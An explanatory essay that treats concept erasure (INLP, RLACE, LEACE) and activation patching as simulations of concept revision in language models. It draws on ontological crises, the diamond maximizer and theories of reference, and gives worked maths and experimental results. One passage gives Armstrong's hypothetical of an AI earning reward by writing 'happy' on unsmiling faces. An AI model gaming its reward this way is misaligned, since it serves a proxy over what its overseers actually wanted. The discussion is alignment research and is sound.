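# Concept erasure and activation patching as simulations of concept revision in language models

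## Ontological crises, and concepts as directions inside a language model

Concept erasure and activation patching are techniques for editing a language model's internal state while it processes text. Concept erasure transforms the model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) so that a stated class of predictors can no longer recover a concept, such as grammatical gender, from them. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another, and the researcher then measures how the output changes. Researchers mostly use both to find out which internal states a model's behaviour depends on. The same edits might also simulate concept revision, in which an agent learns more about the world and refines, splits, replaces or drops a concept it had been using. Concept revision matters to AI safety because of its effect on goals, since a goal framed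 in an old concept may not survive the loss of that concept.

### When a goal outlives its concepts

An agent uses a model of its environment to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this model the agent's ontology and points out that designers may define a goal in terms of the things it contains. If the agent later adopts a better ontology, the goal may not be well defined there. This is an ontological crisis, and the agent cannot plan towards its goal until it resolves the crisis. In De Blanc's example, an agent that models the world with classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is ultimately a function of atoms. If the agent is given quantum physics instead, its new model may not include atoms.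 People go through something similar. LessWrong's wiki entry *ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild a set of preferences without that belief.

De Blanc proposes translating the agent's goal from the old ontology into the new one. He finds it unsatisfactory to define the goal over sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever theory the agent holds, because designers care about changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. If $U$ assigns a value to each state of the old ontology, and $\phi$ maps each state of the new ontology to a probability distribution over old states, the composition $U \circ \phi$ assigns a value to each new state. A search program looks for the $\phi$ that lets each ontology simulate the other as accurately as possible.

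De Blanc's test case is an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then discovers that there are five. The best map from ten runs of the search matches each new end to the corresponding old end, the second new place to the second old one, and the fourth new place to the third old one. It splits the middle place about equally between the second and third old places (0.503 and 0.496). The map preserves the goal, with a value of 1 at the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere. But if the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same map would give the new second place a value of 1 and the middle place a value of 0.503, and it is far from obvious that anyone who set the original goal meant that. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it becomes intractable for large ontologies.

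### The diamond maximizer

*Diamond maximizer*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, asks for a program that would create as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The setup deliberately excludes two other sources of difficulty, the complexity of human values and a shortage of computing power. Much of the remaining difficulty lies in connecting "diamond" to whatever the agent's model of the world turns out to contain, which Arbital calls the ontology identification problem.

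Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes hypothetical programmers who know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. Their agent stores every atom as an object with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The programmers can then write the goal as a count of type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. Carbon is a primitive in this scheme, because the model doesn't represent what makes an atom carbon.

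Then the agent finds evidence that atoms have nuclei. The sensible response would be to conclude that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along, and to keep counting those. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and concedes that there is not even a candidate formula for it. An agent that can only consider universes of classical atoms would instead settle on the simplest such universe that fits the experiments. That universe contains a gigantic computer, built of classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. So the agent tries to maximize diamond in the universe outside that imagined computer. In effect it cares only about fundamental carbon, which doesn't exist.

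Rebinding also forces decisions that the old goal left open. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts, since it forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but weighs more. Arbital's definition of diamond allows any number of neutrons, but only someone who already knew about neutrons could have written it. The problem can also arise without new physics. According to Arbital, an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it learns anything new about what they are made of.

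In a comment beneath the article, a reader objects that the whole problem is an artifact of the toy example, in which the designers wrote the goal by hand into a fixed model. The reader argues that an agent that had learned what a word means from experience could use the same learning mechanism to work out what the word refers to under a new theory. Language models do learn their concepts from data, so the objection has more force for them than for the diamond maximizer. It also implies a prediction that a learned concept will still refer to what it was meant to refer to when the surrounding theory changes. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a concept to keep its referent, but researchers can at least observe what models do.

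### Why edit a model instead of teaching it

It is hard to run a controlled test of concept revision by giving a language model new information, though this is the most obvious method. A new fact rarely changes only one concept, and the researcher does not know where in the computation the change happened or how large it was.

An experimenter who edits a model chooses which concept to change, when to change it, and by how much. They can also run the same prompt without the edit, or with a matched control, which is an edit of the same size in the same place but along a random, shuffled or irrelevant direction. Any difference between the runs is then due to the one thing the experimenter altered. This method requires that the concept can be found and changed somewhere in the model.

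### The residual stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models at issue here are transformers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the picture of them on which the edits rely. At each token position the model keeps a vector, the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a vector that encodes the token itself, and then passes through a stack of layers. Attention layers carry information from one position to another; MLP layers, which are small feed-forward networks, process each position separately. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back in, so that the final vector is simply a sum:

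$$h_{\text{final}} = \text{embedding} + \text{output of layer 1} + \text{output of layer 2} + \dots$$

A fixed matrix then turns the final vector into a score for every token that could come next.

Because layers pass on information by adding to the stream, an experimenter can add a vector too, and later layers will process it along with everything the earlier layers wrote. Elhage and colleagues stress that information stays in the stream unless a layer actively deletes it. They also note that the stream has no privileged set of axes. Rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. There is therefore no particular reason for a concept to sit in one coordinate. Researchers instead look for a direction in the space, which has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large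 one.

### Reading, adding and removing a direction

The linear representation hypothesis holds that such directions exist. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace an early form of it to word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". In the formal version given in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), each concept has its own vector, and the hidden state is the sum of the vectors of the concepts present. If this description were complete, revising a concept would mean changing one term of the sum.

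Researchers find a concept direction in two main ways. One is to take pairs of inputs that differ in a single concept and subtract one representation from the other, which *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) illustrates with "men" and "women". The other is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, and use its weights as the direction. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe for factuality. They wrote yes/no questions, recorded the residual stream while the model processed the answer "Yes" or "No", and trained a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. They tested it on the remaining 10%.

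To show the arithmetic in three dimensions, let the activation be $h = (2, 1, 5)$ and the concept direction be the unit vector $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$.

- **Reading** the concept means taking the inner product: $h \cdot v = 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2$. The activation carries 2 units of the concept.
- **Adding** 3 units gives $h + 3v = (3.8, 3.4, 5)$. A second reading now yields 5.
- **Removing** the concept means subtracting exactly what the reading found: $h - 2v = (0.8, -0.6, 5)$. A second reading yields 0, and everything perpendicular to $v$ is as it was, including the third coordinate.

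In a real model, the experimenter also chooses where to add the vector. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes the addition as $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and applies it at chosen layers and token positions.

A second concept in the example has direction $w = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$. Removing the first concept lowers the component of $h$ along $w$ from 4.6 to 3.64, although the removal was meant to affect only the first concept. The two directions are not perpendicular, so removing the component along one changes the component along the other.

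### Where the hypothesis gives out

Overlap of this kind is normal. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) shows that the number of concepts a model can store and still read out linearly may be exponential in its number of neurons. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model stores more than $d$ concepts as directions, some must overlap. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that a direction can also drift between layers or languages.

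Some concepts are not single directions. In the counterexamples that Lee and colleagues collect, the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles, and numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral. These cases refute the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that every feature a network uses has a linear direction. The weak form holds only that some features do, and because almost no evidence could refute it, Lee and colleagues doubt that it deserves to be called a hypothesis. They want researchers to make the claim for one feature at a time, in a named model, layer and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses.

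The researcher's concept may also differ from the model's. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT that other researchers trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black" and "white" discs reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A researcher trying to erase "black" from that model would have been targeting a category that did not match the model's. Even 99% accuracy shows only that the information can be decoded. Testing whether later layers use it requires an intervention.

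Lampinen and colleagues followed their factuality direction through whole conversations with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and their results complicate any planned edit. They had deliberately chosen a direction that still worked when the prompt told the model to answer every question with the opposite of the truth. When they replayed a conversation about the model's own consciousness, general science questions stayed where they were along the direction, but questions about consciousness changed sides, so answers that had read as non-factual now read as factual. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the readings shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. The researchers take this as a sign of role play more than of changed belief. They could not verify that the factuality direction itself drives the model's answers, but in separate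 experiments they found that steering along a direction can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. A direction fitted on one sort of text may therefore mean something else where the experimenter applies it.

### Four revisions and four edits

The table pairs each kind of concept revision with the edit meant to imitate it.

| Revision | Example | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate: the new model of the world has no such concept | The believer who loses faith in God | Concept erasure: transform the activations until no linear probe recovers the concept better than a constant guess. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does so with the smallest mean squared change |
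| Split: one concept gives way to several narrower ones | Carbon becomes carbon-12 and carbon-14 | Division: put two narrower directions where the model had one |
| Replace: a different concept takes over the old one's place | Quantum fields where there had been atoms | Concept swap: exchange the activation's components along two concept directions and leave the rest alone |
| Refine: the same thing, under a better description | Carbon atoms turn out to be nuclei with six protons | Activation patching: take the state from a donor run, in which the model has read the new information, and put it into a recipient run, in which it has not |

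## What it takes to revise a concept and keep its referent

All four edits change what a model computes, but they may not preserve what its concepts refer to. Someone who learns that France borders Brazil, by way of French Guiana, thinks differently about France but is still thinking about France, unlike someone who switches to thinking about China. Adopting a better ontology should change an agent's conception of a thing without changing which thing it is thinking about. So an edit that makes a model answer questions about France as though they were about China does not simulate an ontology shift, however precise the edit is.

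An edit therefore passes if the model's later behaviour still concerns the intended referent, the thing in the world that someone meant a concept or goal to be about. Applying this standard requires an account of what ties a concept to a thing, particularly when much of what people believed about the thing was false. Philosophers have mostly studied this problem for words.

### Descriptions and samples

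On a descriptive theory of reference, speakers attach a description to each word, and the word refers to whatever fits that description. For "water", the description might be "the clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes and falls as rain". If nothing fits, the word refers to nothing. If speakers revise the description, the word may come to refer to something else.

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed an alternative in the early 1970s, the causal theory. Speakers fix what a word refers to by applying it to samples, and other speakers pick the word up from them. Putnam's rule for water is roughly:

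$$x \text{ is water} \iff x \text{ is the same liquid as the stuff we actually call "water"}$$

Two samples are the same liquid if they share the physical properties that matter, usually their hidden structure. People can use the word "water" without knowing what that structure is. A description may help them recognize water, but it does not determine what water is.

Putnam used a thought experiment to argue that a speaker's psychological state does not by itself fix what his words refer to. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that its lakes contain a different liquid, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings about what each called "water". Putnam concluded that the man on Earth was nevertheless referring to H₂O and his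 double to XYZ. If he is right, a researcher who looks only at a model's activations may likewise be unable to find out what those activations refer to.

The two theories give different answers when a description proves false. Putnam imagined discovering that all cats had always been robots controlled from Mars. The philosopher Jerrold Katz held that "cat" means a certain sort of animal, so in this case there would never have been any cats. On the causal theory, cats exist and are robots, because "cat" refers to whatever the familiar samples turn out to be. An agent instructed to protect cats would therefore protect the robots on Putnam's reading but have nothing to protect on Katz's.

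In *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, Hao sets out the problems with both theories. Descriptive theories cannot explain how a scientific term keeps referring to the same thing while the theory around it changes. Critics say causal theories make reference too easy and leave no room for terms that fail to refer. Hao defends a hybrid in which a term carries a description of what its referent causes under particular experimental conditions, and that description stays true when the wider theory is rejected. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth depends on each natural kind having an essence, and that scientific classification does not support this assumption. Putnam himself allowed that which properties matter depends on people's interests. He wrote that in some contexts a person may call XYZ water because they are using it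 as water.

### Mass, phlogiston and jade

An old concept may have one successor in the new theory (refinement), several (splitting), or none (elimination). Carbon is a case of refinement, because the six-proton nucleus is its only serious successor. Other cases in the history of science are harder.

Newtonian physicists used "mass" for what they took to be a single quantity. Relativity offers two candidates. Rest mass, $m$, is the same for every observer, while relativistic mass, $M$, grows with speed:

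$$M = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

Here $v$ is the body's speed and $c$ the speed of light. A body with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg at six-tenths of the speed of light. At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, the two quantities differ by about five parts in a billion, so Newtonians had no reason to distinguish them. But neither quantity fits everything they believed about mass. They believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is exactly true of $M$ but only approximately true of $m$. They also believed that a body's mass does not depend on its speed, which is true only of $m$.

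Hartry Field took up this kind of case in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that there is no fact of the matter about which quantity the Newtonians meant, and that their word partially referred to both, a relation called partial denotation. A natural way to read old sentences on this view is to count a sentence as true if it holds of both quantities, false if it holds of neither, and without a definite truth value if it holds of only one.

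Others have counted the successors of Newtonian mass differently. In a passage reproduced in *Meaning spaces*, Thomas Kuhn held that Newtonian and Einsteinian mass have different referents, since Newtonian mass is conserved and Einsteinian mass can turn into energy. Some physicists would rather do without relativistic mass. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, notes that Einstein defined two relativistic masses in 1905 and later avoided the concept. If only rest mass survives, the change looks more like refinement. *What is mass?* (2005) finds that the Newtonian concept has split into inertial mass, active gravitational mass and passive gravitational mass. An experimenter who wants to divide a model's concept in two would therefore have to choose which division to impose, and experts may not agree on one.

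Phlogiston is a standard example of elimination. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things give off this substance. Nothing fits that description, because burning things take up oxygen. Yet when Joseph Priestley collected a gas in which candles burned unusually well, he called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without its phlogiston. Taken as a description, the phrase refers to nothing, but the gas was oxygen, and much of what Priestley reported about it was true.

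In 1978, Philip Kitcher proposed settling the reference of each use of "dephlogisticated air" separately. Priestley referred to oxygen when he meant the gas in front of him, but to nothing when he meant whatever is left of air once the phlogiston has gone. Critics doubt that anyone can reliably sort the uses. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) argues that phlogiston theory got part of the causal structure of the world right, and that some of its central terms can count as referring. On either account, an experimenter who simulates the abandonment of phlogiston theory by erasing everything connected with phlogiston would also erase true beliefs about oxygen.

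Jade turned out to be two minerals. Jadeite contains sodium and aluminium, and nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron, but they have the same texture. People had always called both of them jade, so there were now two kinds of jade. Putnam pointed out that there would also be two kinds of water if H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth. The word "water" excludes XYZ only because none of the original samples contained it. A new distinction therefore splits a concept if the old samples lie on both sides of it. If they all lie on one side, whatever is on the other side was never part of the concept.

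For a machine-learning system, the nearest thing to samples is its data. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes a classifier trained on images that show the same digit twice, one copy above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit would also be enough to classify the image. The classifier can learn which distinctions are worth drawing only from further images in which some of these features no longer occur together. If the new images have a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom.

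### A test with diamonds

Suppose a model has instructions to preserve the diamonds in a collection, and its concept of diamond is a crystal of carbon atoms that each weigh exactly twelve atomic mass units. It then learns that carbon has isotopes, which differ in their number of neutrons. About one in ninety natural carbon atoms is carbon-13, so natural diamonds do not quite fit the model's concept. The diamond maximizer thought experiment involves a similar discovery. An experimenter can test a language model by offering it a series of choices and observing which stones it keeps.

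| Item in the collection | If the model follows the substance | If it follows the old description | If it follows the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural diamond with the label "diamond" | Keep | Discard | Keep |
| Natural diamond whose label gives only its composition and crystal structure | Keep | Discard | Discard |
| Diamond of pure carbon-12, also without the word on its label | Keep | Keep | Discard |
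| Quartz crystal with the trade name "Herkimer diamond" | Discard | Discard | Keep |

No single choice shows whether a model is following the substance or the word. A model that keeps the natural diamond with the ordinary label could be doing either, and telling which also requires its choices about the unlabelled stones and the quartz.

The model may also follow no coherent rule. Its choices might change when the experimenter reorders the items or rewords the question, or it might keep a stone while explaining that the stone is not a diamond. The collection should also contain other gems, so that the experimenter can detect a change of subject. A model that consistently kept the sapphires and answered questions about diamonds with facts about sapphires would be coherent, but it would have changed the subject from diamonds to sapphires.

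Armstrong describes a simple case in which an AI could follow a word instead of the thing it refers to. The AI gets a reward for images of smiling people, all of which have "happy" written on them, while images of people who are not smiling have "sad" written on them. As long as the caption always matches the face, the rewards are consistent with following either one. Once the AI can write captions itself, it can earn the reward by putting "happy" on an unsmiling face. Many language models receive only text, so following the word is a particularly plausible failure for them.

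Current models have been trained on text about isotopes, so an experimenter running this test would have to invent a mineral or find a way to suppress that information. They should also test the unedited model with a plain-text description of the discovery in its prompt, because it might misclassify the quartz as diamond even without an edit. The experimenter should prioritize the model's choices over its definitions when scoring, because a model may produce a textbook definition of diamond while sorting the stones by something else.

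### When a case has no right answer

The diamond maximizer also had to classify carbon-14, which is radioactive. Half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, so nobody could preserve a diamond made of it for long. The person who wrote the instructions probably never considered this. Here it makes more sense to check whether the model is consistent than to mark its answer right or wrong.

Armstrong thinks concepts vary a good deal in this respect. He uses "concept extrapolation" to mean carrying a concept over into a new model of the world. He says energy and inertial mass each had essentially one successor after relativity, a more confident judgement about mass than Field's. Temperature had at least two successors, the physicist's derivative of energy with respect to entropy and the feeling of hot or cold. He sees no real extrapolation of air and fire from the ancient theory of four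 elements, although the prediction that a rock will sink in a pond carried over easily. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objects that people still talk about air and mostly agree on what it is. Armstrong asks whether they would still agree on another planet.

If a concept can be revised in several ways, an agent can combine the revised versions instead of choosing one. Armstrong suggests doing this conservatively, for instance by adding the logarithms of the values that each version assigns. Suppose one reading of the diamond goal counts every diamond and another counts only stable ones. Plan A preserves 100 diamonds, of which 99 are carbon-14, so it scores 100 on the first reading and 1 on the second. Plan B preserves 40 stable diamonds and scores 40 on both. Simple addition favours plan A, by 101 to 80. With natural logarithms, plan A gets $\ln 100 + \ln 1 \approx 4.6$ and plan B gets $\ln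 40 + \ln 40 \approx 7.4$, so the agent chooses plan B, which does reasonably well on both readings.

Combining the readings conservatively doesn't work when they are opposites. Filan imagines a person who wants a high bank balance. This preference could be extrapolated to mean that they always will, or that they will want a low balance once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and no compromise serves both. Armstrong replies that an agent should ignore such a reversal unless something in the person's behaviour points to it, and he calls the conservative combination a placeholder for a fuller method. For diamonds, his advice means starting from the circumstances in which people first collected them, where their preferences were clear, and not reversing those preferences without evidence.

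The AI researcher Richard Ngo is more pessimistic. In *Which values are stable under ontology*, he describes human values as generalizations of rough heuristics for satisfying innate drives, which evolved as proxies for genetic fitness. He expects few such concepts to fit neatly into a much more sophisticated ontology. One of his examples is a person who values not betting. Any action under uncertainty is a kind of bet, and someone who has fully internalized this may struggle to keep caring about avoiding bets. A commenter disputes the example because betting combines high risk with high reward and buying groceries does not, so the category is still usable even if it isn't fundamental.

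Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argues that real values survive any ontology shift. People did not stop valuing one another when they concluded that humans are collections of atoms without immortal souls. Ruthenis compares a believer who learns that God does not exist to a child who comes home to find that there is no cake. Both are disappointed, but neither has new values. Other commenters reject the comparison because, for the believer, God's existence makes other things good, whereas the child's liking for cake never depended on having cake that evening.

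Much of this disagreement seems to be about whether a value attaches to a thing or to a description. People could go on valuing their neighbours, whatever the neighbours were made of, because the neighbours were still there. If God does not exist, the believer has no sample to point to, and a value defined by God's will can attach only to a description. Diamond is more like the neighbours than like God, so the four choices in the table have right answers. An experiment on a concept like happiness or consent would have fewer right answers.

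### Whether a model's states refer at all

The argument so far depends on the assumption that some state inside a language model is about diamond, which is open to dispute. A model trained only on text has had no contact with diamonds, and its states may relate words only to other words.

The causal theory suggests a reply. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his linguistic community could tell the difference. A language model also gets its words from people who have dealt with the things they name, so its word "diamond" might refer to diamond even if its own understanding is thin. But Putnam did not think that a word keeps its standard referent no matter how a speaker uses it, so the model would need some minimum of competence. His argument is also about words in a shared language. Even if the word "diamond" in the model's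 output refers to diamond, it doesn't follow that the direction the experimenter edits in the residual stream does.

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between an alignment researcher and a philosopher, discusses a hypothetical internal state that becomes active when a network sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow at night. We would naturally say that the network has mistaken the cow for a horse. But if a state represents whatever it correlates with, this one represents "horse, or cow at night", and the network has made no mistake. A theory of representation has to allow for error, and one based on correlation alone does not. A linear probe measures only correlation, so it has the same problem.

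The philosopher's preferred answer is teleosemantics, which explains representation in terms of function. The function of a heart is to pump blood, because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and a heart that stops is malfunctioning. Similarly, a state represents horses if training selected it for responding to horses, even if it sometimes responds to a cow. This theory is hard to apply to edited models, because training never selected the state that an experimenter puts in. It is also hard to apply to unedited models, because training selects them for predicting the next token, and a model that calls the earth flat may have predicted the text correctly.

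In a comment on the dialogue, one reader proposes a more practical criterion: a "horse" state is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions, such as about what a flashlight would show. If the network confidently predicts a horse and the light shows a cow, the state was mistaken. But if the network gave each animal an even chance, it is fair to say the state meant "horse or cow at night". An experimenter can apply this criterion without settling what representation is, by testing what an edited model predicts will happen when someone burns, scratches or weighs a stone.

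The diamond test can also use a standard from outside the model. The philosopher in the dialogue compares a language model's errors to those of Wikipedia, which is wrong only relative to what its readers take it to be about. An outside standard may be enough for a question about goals. The people who asked for diamonds to be preserved meant a particular substance, and they can check whether the model preserves it, even if nothing in the model refers to anything.

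Researchers can examine a model's internal state in a similar way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature, which is a direction that a model has learned, as letting the model "same-track" a thing, or recognize it under many different descriptions. The paper's example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, which researchers checked in three ways. The feature was sensitive, because it responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. It was specific, because only the bridge produced its strongest activations. It also had causal effects, because when researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in reply to unrelated questions, including one about the most fattening food at McDonald's.

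Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge a dispute about sparse autoencoders, the networks that researchers used to find this feature. Critics question whether the features these networks find are really the model's own, and some of the features fail to generalize to new data. But the three checks apply to any direction, including one that an experimenter has altered. For diamond, the experimenter would check whether the altered state still responds to a natural stone under an unfamiliar label, whether it remains inactive for quartz, and whether changing its strength changes which stones the model keeps.

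## Removing a concept by linear erasure

Concept erasure is the edit meant to imitate eliminating a concept. To fit an eraser, a researcher needs a set of activations, each labeled with the concept's value, such as whether a biography describes a woman or a man.

### From repeated projection to a formula

One way to remove a concept is to train a linear probe for it and subtract the component of each activation along the probe's direction. One subtraction is often not enough, because a new probe can still detect the concept along another direction. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats these two steps, training each new probe on what is left. The following year, Elazar and colleagues used INLP in amnesic probing, which removes a concept such as part of speech from a model's activations and measures how much worse the model becomes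 at predicting words. A drop in performance suggests that the model was using the concept.

RLACE, a method from 2022, replaced the repeated probes with what *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes as an adversarial game. One side trains a linear predictor to recover the concept, and the other adjusts a projection of limited rank to prevent it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares RLACE with INLP on five language models, where the concept to be erased is whether an answer is correct. It reports the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. In Llama-3B, RLACE lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.48, while INLP left it at 0.73 after 32 rounds.

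*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) uses a formula in place of the repeated steps and adversarial game of earlier methods. The formula is based on a simple test of whether any linear predictor could predict the concept.

### When no linear predictor can succeed

Let $x$ be an activation and let $z$ be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. A linear predictor computes $b + w \cdot x$. The activations have linear guardedness if no such predictor does better than the best constant guess, under any convex loss. (Squared error and logistic loss are both convex. With a convex loss, averaging several predictions for the same label never costs more than the average of their separate losses.)

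Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness holds exactly when the activations have zero covariance with the label. The covariance can be written as

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x,z) = \Pr(z=1)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid z=1] - \mathbb{E}[x]\big)$$

so it is zero exactly when activations with the concept have the same mean as activations in general, and therefore the same mean as activations without it.

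If the two classes have the same mean activation, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Replacing each of a linear predictor's predictions with its average prediction for that class does not raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Since the predictor is linear, its average prediction for a class equals its prediction at the class's mean activation. The classes share that mean, so the replacement makes the same guess for every input.

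Now suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant guess, and measure errors with logistic loss. The best constant guess is the base rate $p = \Pr(z=1)$. If it is optimal, a small change in the weights away from $w = 0$ cannot reduce the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ must be zero there. That derivative is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p - z)\,x] = -\operatorname{Cov}(x,z)$$

so the covariance is zero as well. With more than two classes the same argument applies to each class, and the covariances form the columns of a matrix, $\Sigma_{xz}$.

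An experimenter therefore only has to set a covariance to zero, rather than guard against every possible probe one at a time. The covariance depends only on averages over the data.

### The LEACE formula

An affine edit has the form $r(x) = Ax + b$. Its output has covariance $A\Sigma_{xz}$ with the label, so it achieves linear guardedness exactly when $A\Sigma_{xz} = 0$. Many edits meet this condition, including $A = 0$, which destroys everything else too. LEACE is the one with the smallest mean squared change, $\mathbb{E}\|r(x) - x\|^2$:

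$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

The factors apply from right to left:

- $x - \mu$ subtracts the mean activation.
- $W$ is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the activations' covariance $\Sigma$ (a pseudoinverse if some directions never vary). After whitening, the activations vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated.
- $P$ projects onto the whitened cross-covariance, $W\Sigma_{xz}$. A two-valued concept gives a single direction, and a concept with $k$ classes gives at most $k - 1$.
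- $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original activation.

Whitening matters because the coordinates of an activation are usually correlated. Some of what lies along the concept's direction is predictable from parts of the activation that have nothing to do with the concept. LEACE leaves this predictable part in place. For a two-valued concept with $c = \Sigma_{xz}$, and with $\Sigma$ invertible, the formula reduces to

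$$r(x) = x - c\,\frac{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c}$$

The numerator is the least-squares linear prediction of the concept minus its average. LEACE moves each activation along $c$ until that prediction is the same for every input.

Consider activations in two dimensions with mean 0 and covariance

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose the cross-covariance with the concept points along $(1, 0)$. For the activation $(3, 1)$, whitening gives about $(1.52, 0.11)$. The projection takes this to $(1.39, -0.37)$, and undoing the whitening gives $(2.5, 0)$. Subtracting that from the original leaves $(0.5, 1)$.

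In this case it is easy to check that no affine edit does better. Only the first coordinate has any covariance with the concept, so the edited activation can depend only on the second coordinate, $x_2$. The second coordinate can stay as it was. The best replacement for the first is its least-squares prediction from the second, which is $\tfrac{2}{4}x_2 = 0.5x_2$. The mean squared change is the variance of $x_1 - 0.5x_2$:

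$$4 - 2(0.5)(2) + 0.25(4) = 3$$

Setting the first coordinate to zero would also achieve linear guardedness. It would send $(3, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$, but the mean squared change would be 4, the full variance of $x_1$. This edit is an orthogonal projection, which earlier work had assumed to be the least destructive choice.

Belrose and colleagues tested the formula on short biographies, using the final embeddings of BERT, an early language model from Google. LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close to chance but took about a hundred times as long. After LEACE, the accuracy of a classifier that predicted the subject's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Across professions, the gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognized members of a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they fitted a new profession classifier to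 the erased embeddings.

### Erasing part of speech at every layer

Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing with LEACE, a less destructive eraser than INLP, and compared the results. They erased part of speech, with 18 tags, from one layer of BERT at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of the model's 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, but it removed nearly half the dimensions, so there is little reason to attribute the damage to the loss of part of speech. LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Linear probes predict part of speech best from earlier layers, so probe accuracy is a poor guide to where an experimenter should edit.

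They then erased part of speech from every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. Erasing a concept at one layer changes the activations that reach the next, so erasers fitted to the unedited model might not fully remove the concept from later layers. They therefore fitted an eraser to the first layer, applied it, ran the edited activations through to the next layer, and fitted another there, continuing through every layer.

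The experiments used three LLaMA models from Meta and four Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI. A separate program supplied the part-of-speech tags. The researchers fitted the erasers on about four million tokens and tested them on about four million more. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same rank at each layer. They also tried spectral attribute removal (SAL), another eraser that achieves linear guardedness but ignores correlations between features. The table gives the loss in predicting text, in bits per byte, where higher is worse. The last column gives the loss of a baseline that predicts from overall token frequencies alone.

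| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
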